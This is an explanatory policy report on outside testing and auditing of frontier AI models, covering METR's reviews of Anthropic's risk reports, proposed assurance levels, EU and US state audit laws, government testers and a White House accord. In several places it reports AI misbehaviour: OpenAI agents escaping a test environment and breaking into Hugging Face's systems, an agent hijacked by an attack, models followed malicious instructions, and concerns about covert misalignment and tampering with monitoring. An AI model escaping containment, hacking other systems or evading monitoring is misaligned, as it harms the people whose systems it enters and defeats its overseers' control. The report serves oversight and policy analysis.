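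The best access arrangements improved soon afterwards. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that its broad analysis and deep access had let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. But only four companies took part, all voluntarily, so the pilot is weak evidence of the access an ordinary evaluator gets.

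### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust an audit. The levels describe the auditor's confidence rather than the company's safety, so an audit at a high level could still find that the company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
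| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some reasoning and internal information | Standard tests found no serious problem in this system | The company's documents may not match what it does |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, detailed safety documents, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in areas nobody sampled, secret models, deliberate fraud |
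| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden a major training run | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

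The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. A main reason to go further is that an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. For example, the auditor might examine a well-protected chatbot while staff use a more capable model internally with fewer safeguards.

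At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors have to establish that nobody has left out anything important, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. An employee could switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a secret model, auditors would need to account for how the company used its computing power, which is technically difficult. They would also have to keep monitoring the company, because a small change could invalidate an earlier conclusion. The records they would need are often the ones the company most wants to protect. The paper's guess is that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments begin soon.

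### Giving access without giving away the model

The simplest solution is for testers to work at the developer's offices or on locked-down laptops. Companies already use a similar arrangement before mergers, when "clean teams" examine a competitor's secrets but stay out of decisions in which they would have a conflict of interest. On-site review can be used now, but the host can severely limit it. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers for METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

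A secure computing environment can protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions. Each side loads its own material and neither can copy the other's, so the developer can't train on the test. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried such a system, built with PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, and security features of Nvidia chips. The pilot worked, but it used only small models that weren't in any product, and the method must become much more efficient before it can handle a frontier model.

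Government institutes and a few specialists already test model variants without safeguards, but these variants need especially careful containment. In all four incidents that Anthropic described, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, in tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Developers should therefore check the test environment as carefully as the tester.

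Cryptography might eventually let a company prove something about a model without revealing the model. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the company publishes a tamper-evident fingerprint of its system, then produces a certificate that the system with that fingerprint has a stated property. Anyone can check the certificate without learning anything else. Researchers are working on such proofs for fairness and privacy, but they still take too much computation for practical use at scale. They also couldn't replace a red team looking for unexpected problems, because a proof can only establish a property that someone has already specified precisely. Simpler tools that detect whether a model has changed through an ordinary interface are closer to use, but how well they work is still uncertain.

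### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best recent example of what access can change. The *Risk Report* (2026) covers *misalignment*, where a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

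In October, three METR researchers assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

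METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker with each more capable release.

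The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Black-box tests of Claude would have done little to reveal this, because the monitoring runs inside Anthropic. Reading internal documents was enough to find the problem, but METR couldn't check whether those documents were accurate or complete, and the public can't see the examples that changed METR's view.

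In September, after METR had agreed to do this review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The objection about authority is hard to answer, but METR's record on independence is better than SE Gyges allows. In an earlier review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research.

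Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for two more assessments, published on 5 November, sharing a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

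METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know that something is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't offer theirs without seeing it. METR could publish everything it wrote when it had shallow access in October. It learned more from deep access in November but could show the public less of its reasoning. Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible, since helping competitors move faster could make AI development more dangerous as well as hurt Anthropic's business. Someone independent of both Anthropic and METR would have to read the full version to find out whether the redactions went further than that explanation justifies.

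## Which laws require outside testing or audits?

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic let it. Lawmakers have begun to limit developers' choice about whether to allow outside review, but less than the term "mandatory AI audits" suggests. The table compares the four main laws on frontier models in the European Union and the United States.

| Law | Who is covered | What someone must test or check | Who does it | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
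|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", usually above 10^25 training operations | The model, including by attacking it | The developer | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | The company's compliance with part of the Act | An outside auditor the company hires | The public and two state bodies, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
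| California SB 53 | The same group as in Illinois | Catastrophic risks, by the company's own published method | The company and any outsiders it chooses | The public, in summary | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same group | The same as in California | The same as in California | The public, in summary | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only the EU law requires anyone to attack a model, and the developer's own staff can do it. The Illinois law is the only one that requires an outsider to be involved, but that person doesn't have to attack the model. None of the four laws would make the online retailer test its refund agent, because the retailer doesn't train a frontier model. New York's law, for example, excludes companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements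 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add others. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

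The article doesn't specify who should do the adversarial testing. The Act's preamble mentions internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives, so a company can comply using only its own red team. The company must describe the tests in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can demand but the public has no right to see.

In the EU, the provisions for outside testing are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that follow it get a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers testing.

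Under that chapter, a signatory has qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It gives them enough access, information and time to do the job properly. There are two exemptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through a full assessment.
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

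A company that relies on either exemption has to justify it in a report to the AI Office. The exemption for similar models is sensible for small updates, since a full outside test of each one would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But the company makes the comparison itself, and anything the original assessment missed can go unnoticed in the newer model too. The exemption for failed searches could be important because few people do this work. A company could make its search more likely to fail by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse, so the AI Office would have to look at the terms as well as the result.

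The chapter continues to apply after release. Signatories promise a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. This is the kind of safe harbour Stanford HAI wanted, but it seems to help evaluators whom the company has accepted much more than outsiders who find a jailbreak on their own.

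A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it meets Article 55 in some other adequate way. It can argue that thorough internal red teaming is enough, and the article's wording supports that argument fairly well. The Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that such companies may face more requests for information and model access.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents it requested don't show whether the company complies. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The office can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. None of the American state laws provides for third-party evaluators whom the developer has neither chosen nor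 hired.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can order companies to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine those that break the rules or refuse access for an evaluation. For a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation when it starts one, so a lack of announcements is poor evidence that it has not started any.

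### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. These duties apply to ordinary companies as well as frontier developers. Before selling a system, providers must test it against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. They must also make it suitably resistant to attacks, including inputs designed to cause errors.

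Most of these providers will check their own compliance. The main exception among the uses the Act lists is biometric identification. Providers of these systems must go to a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has approved to assess products, if they haven't fully applied recognised European standards. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. AI in a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as a lift, generally goes through that product's approval process.

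This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an outsider to test an AI system, and it doesn't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). National authorities will enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for most breaches.

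### Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, these companies must hire a third party to conduct an independent audit every year.

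Section 10(d) describes this as an audit of compliance "with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements mostly concern the company's documents and commitments. The company must publish a *frontier AI framework*, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

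The auditor therefore has to find out whether the company did what it promised, and can do so without sending the model a prompt. If a framework commits the company to having outside biologists attack every major model before release, the auditor would check that they did and report a deviation if they hadn't. If the framework commits the company only to "consider external input where appropriate", the company can hardly deviate from it. The Act requires each framework to describe how the company approaches using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it sets no minimum. Given the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave companies' safety policies, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework even though the framework protects the public poorly.

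The audit leaves out some important matters. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the auditor needn't check whether they met that deadline, because the duty is in section 15. The auditor would check only whether the company followed its own procedure for identifying and responding to incidents. The Act also concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. An attack like EchoLeak, which steals one company's files, would normally be far too small to qualify.

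The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It is entitled to every document reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of those the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material at the company's offices and take no copies. This is much better access than most outside evaluators had in January 2026, although the Act doesn't expressly mention access to the model.

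Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning the company's shares. It is less clear whether they would stop an auditor from also earning consulting fees from the company, as Arthur Andersen did, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest" and has no explicit rule against auditors checking their own work. The company also chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year.

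Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain in general terms what it removed and why. If either office asks to see the report, the company can still provide a redacted version. The Act doesn't require the company to hand over an unredacted report, though the legislature evidently expected the state to obtain some, because another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.

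A company that fails to get an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, but it is more than *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated an audit lasting weeks or months would cost. For a large developer, the stronger deterrent is probably a published report, signed by a named auditor, stating that the company broke its promises.

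### California

California legislators considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. A 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to have a third party check every year that they were following their own safety protocols. The checks were to start in 2030, to allow time for the growth of what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors. Legislators had dropped the requirement by September, when the committee (2025) listed its removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Another of these changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

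California's governor signed a pared-down SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, for each new model, a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, if at all. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that California makes companies publish information that the EU requires them to give to regulators. Penalties can reach $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

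A developer can comply with SB 53's disclosure rule by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. This is useful to journalists, customers and competitors, who can see that the model had no outside testing. But the law doesn't require enough detail for readers to distinguish a long evaluation from a brief one. A developer that gave METR six weeks and one that gave a paid consultant an afternoon could both truthfully report that "external experts evaluated the model."

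On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires audits.

SB 813 creates a category of *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how auditors can apply, what qualifies them and when it may remove them. The agency must consider, among other things, their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. As in Illinois, those companies may pay the auditors, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome.

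The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no one has to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop or run an AI system in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework "voluntary".

The committee's *SB 813* (2026) analysis, from 1 July, describes an earlier version of the bill, in which a new seven-member commission would have written two levels of standard, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that went substantially beyond it. The final law has no commission and no such standards. Instead, the agency will set criteria for the auditors and convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Some summaries of SB 813, including the one at the top of GovBuddy's page, still describe the abandoned commission.

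A developer might volunteer for an audit to help defend itself in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive. The developer could therefore cite the audit as evidence that it took care. How much this helps will depend on how judges and juries weigh the evidence and how demanding the standard was.

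AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public register. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An ordinary red team probably wouldn't need to register, but a firm that certifies legal compliance would.

The conditions in the enacted version, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out, are more precise than those in Illinois:

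- An auditor can't audit a system, control or assessment that it materially designed, built or ran for the client.
- Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
- The firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit.
- The report has to state what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access.

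AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work would stop a vendor from certifying a filter it sells. The bill's rule on reporting gaps resembles the OWASP AI Exchange's advice to list anything left untested. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The audit report goes to the client, and the bill gives no one else a right to read it.

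So by 2029 California will have rules for AI auditors but, unless it passes another law, will not generally require frontier developers to hire one. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 7 December 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

### New York

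As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would also have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and report to the attorney general every year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that neither New York's final law nor California's kept this requirement, even though California's expert working group had recommended third-party audits.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53. A large developer must therefore summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and state how much third-party evaluators were involved. When Governor Kathy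 Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025, her office said the penalties were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in creating a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will oversee the law and can make rules. It may be able to specify what companies must disclose about their outside evaluators, such as their names and how long they had for testing, without new legislation. It is more doubtful that the office could require an evaluation, because legislators deliberately removed the audit requirement.

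### Massachusetts

The most demanding proposal is in Massachusetts, where legislators have only weeks left to pass it. In July 2026 the state Senate added AI provisions to a large economic development bill. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the text of an amendment dated 23 July, would require independent evaluations of the models as well as an annual compliance audit nearly identical to the one in Illinois.

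The amendment would require a large frontier developer to publish a report on the catastrophic risks from its models at least every 180 days. The report would cover models the company uses only internally if they are materially more capable than anything it has released. An independent evaluator would examine the models for each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluator would make its own assessment of the risks, considering the models' capabilities, the relevant threat models and the company's safeguards. It would also assess how far the models could automate AI research.

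Evaluators would have access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and the company would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would state whether they disagreed with the company's risk report and whether its redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would publish the public version of the evaluation within 30 days of delivering it, though the company could still redact it on the usual grounds.

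This provision does not expressly require the evaluator to attack a model. An evaluator could conceivably read the company's own test results, run a few checks and write its opinion. But it would be hard to assess safeguards credibly without trying to get past them, and an evaluator with access to the models would have little reason not to try. In practice, the provision would probably lead to third-party red teaming, unlike the Illinois audit.

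The rules on independence are also stricter. An evaluator could have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Before starting work, it would have to certify this to the attorney general and list its sources of funding and its other recent engagements with the developer. The developer could pay it market rates only if the attorney general had not arranged other funding. The attorney general would also write standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, and could publish ratings of their work.

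Much of this wording closely follows a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which the California committee quoted at length in its analysis of SB 813. Anthropic's version includes the same access to the most capable models, right to reasonable answers and review of redactions. This overlap helps explain why, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic is at odds with other large technology companies over the proposal. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has had METR review them, so the law would require fewer changes from it than from a competitor that does neither. The other companies can fairly point this out, but it doesn't make the requirement a bad one.

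The bill's prospects are uncertain. On 8 July, the House voted 148 to 2 for its version of the economic development bill, which has no provisions on frontier AI. The Senate passed its own version on 24 July, and six negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the negotiators were still talking on 3 December. One senior negotiator was optimistic, while another warned that legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills then in negotiation. Any bills left unfinished when the session ends on 5 January 2027 will expire.

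The House members could also agree to the rest of the bill and drop the AI provisions, which many of their colleagues have never voted on. The amendment would start the evaluations on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A deal struck on the last day would come after 1 January 2027, so the negotiators may well have to change that date.

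### A federal law could replace the state ones

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

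The two have also introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed as part of a broader package called the Great American AI Act. According to Capitol Releases, which collects statements from members of Congress, the bill would set one national standard with duties tiered by developer size, including risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Lori Trahan's office says in *What They're Saying* that the largest developers would have to submit to the third-party audits. The bill would extend compulsory audits to the whole country, but it could also stop Massachusetts or California from requiring more.

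A developer can satisfy Illinois's SB 315 by complying with a federal scheme instead, if the state agrees that the scheme is at least as strict. The federal scheme must include independent audits of how the company assesses catastrophic risks and reports incidents. Illinois's own required audit is narrower because it doesn't cover the duty to report incidents. These conditions would protect Illinois residents only while following the federal scheme is optional. If Congress overrides state law, it can replace the Illinois audit with a weaker one or with none.

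### Three kinds of duty

The laws and bills require companies to test a model, disclose who tested it, or have someone audit their compliance. A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue releases a new frontier model in June 2028 after a month of red teaming by its own staff alone.

Article 55, as written, lets a developer's own staff meet the EU's duty to test the model if they do the work well and document it. A developer that signed the Code of Practice also needs an outside evaluator or a good argument that one of the exemptions applies. The Commission could still send in its own experts. The Massachusetts amendment, if it becomes law, would also require an independent evaluation within about four months.

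California and New York require developers to disclose who tested their models. A developer that involved no third party can comply by saying so in its transparency report. Illinois requires the same disclosure.

Illinois also requires an audit of the company's compliance. The auditor checks whether the developer's framework commits the company to using outside testers. If it does and the developer didn't use them, the auditor reports a deviation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company relies only on its internal red team under the framework, the auditor can issue a clean report, and the developer can keep selling the model in all three states even if no outsider attacked it before release.

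## What do voluntary accords and government testers add?

The leading developers often allow more outside testing than the law requires. They let government staff attack a model before launch, and they promise outside checks in voluntary accords, but they can stop doing either.

### How a government test works

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but no power to delay a launch. The UK's AISI works on a similar basis. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each. They tested how much the models could help with biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards.

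A developer typically gives government testers an early version of the model shortly before launch. The testers report their findings privately to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The public learns about the test from the developer's system card, the testers' own report if they publish one, or both.

Government testers have had some of the deepest access of any outsiders. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had tested its biological safeguards using unreleased prototypes of them, versions of the model that rarely refuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for misuse. OpenAI could also switch off individual safeguards so that AISI could attack the others separately. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

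That summer CAISI found serious security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses other software on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI, CAISI combined two previously unknown flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. An attacker could then control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

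This is good evidence that government testers find flaws that developers miss. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, because CAISI used its early access to learn how the agent worked, then attacked the product after launch. The account also comes from OpenAI, and a company is less likely to publicise a flaw that took it six months to fix.

### The British and American institutes

Both institutes began in late 2023, when government interest in AI safety surged, and both have since dropped "safety" from their names. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

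CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to a November Associated Press report (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million, which would bring it roughly level with AISI.

AISI still publishes its findings, including awkward ones. Its December report, which said AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, included results for a pre-release Claude model. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

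CAISI also has no permanent leader. One director started in April and lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

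The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership". The statement doesn't address who can change or withhold the centre's findings.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute those findings to suit the industry. Their fear is not evidence that this has happened, and the account of the new reporting arrangement comes from two anonymous sources. ABC News notes that others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. They may be right, but the centre could gain both and still be unable to publish a result the president dislikes.

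The turnover and the silence show that a tester can be independent of developers and still be subject to politics. Security vendors depend on their clients, and METR depends on developers for access. CAISI depends on an administration that wants American AI to lead the world, so the administration would not welcome a damaging finding about an American model.

A damaging finding about a Chinese model is much easier to publish than one about an American model. In September 2025 the centre reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. This may well have been right, but readers will find such comparisons harder to trust if the centre doesn't publish bad results for American models as readily.

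AISI has a similar weakness, since it is part of a government department and a minister could restrict what it publishes. Its main protection is having published so much that people would quickly notice if it stopped. Congress noticed this at the American centre and asked questions, but the American reports hadn't been restored by November.

### Testing models for hacking ability

The US government has also set up a voluntary scheme for testing AI models' hacking abilities. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The order created a 30-day review window in which national security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*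 (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline, and that an official said talks on the next steps were under way.

The government invites developers to take part but can't compel them. Tech Times gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of companies that could take part. The tests take place before a model's general release and measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks, not how well its safeguards work.

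The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, so the developer has no formal obligation to act on a bad result. The developer could delay the model, add filters, offer it only to vetted customers, or release it anyway.

But the government has other powers. Ten days after the order, the ban on foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. A developer whose model does alarmingly well in a voluntary hacking test has to assume that something similar could happen again. This gives developers a strong reason to fix the problem before launch, but also a reason to skip the test.

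### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after the hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

The text contains one page of commitments. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of them, including the central promise of "four layers of controls and audits". The companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed the dates given in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

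| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they don't hack other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
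| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Only the third layer involves outsiders. It commits a company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A company could meet this commitment by hiring specialists to attack its models, or an accounting firm to check that staff followed company procedures. The four commitments don't define "independent".

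Companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The board committee gets the auditor's report, but the accord doesn't commit companies to sharing it with anyone else.

The accord also mentions no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and as of November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. When the task force started work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). American consumer protection law can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken promises this loose.

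The December dates are an improvement, because a company that has hired nobody by December 31 will clearly have missed a deadline. But the companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, which is odd because an auditor needs criteria to audit against. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has reported. The White House says only that each company "will aim to" hold that meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

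Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Auditors have complained too. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect auditors who work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

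Desai's firm sells AI assurance, and strict rules would probably bring established auditors more business. But Desai is still right that a company could keep its promise by choosing the least demanding auditor.

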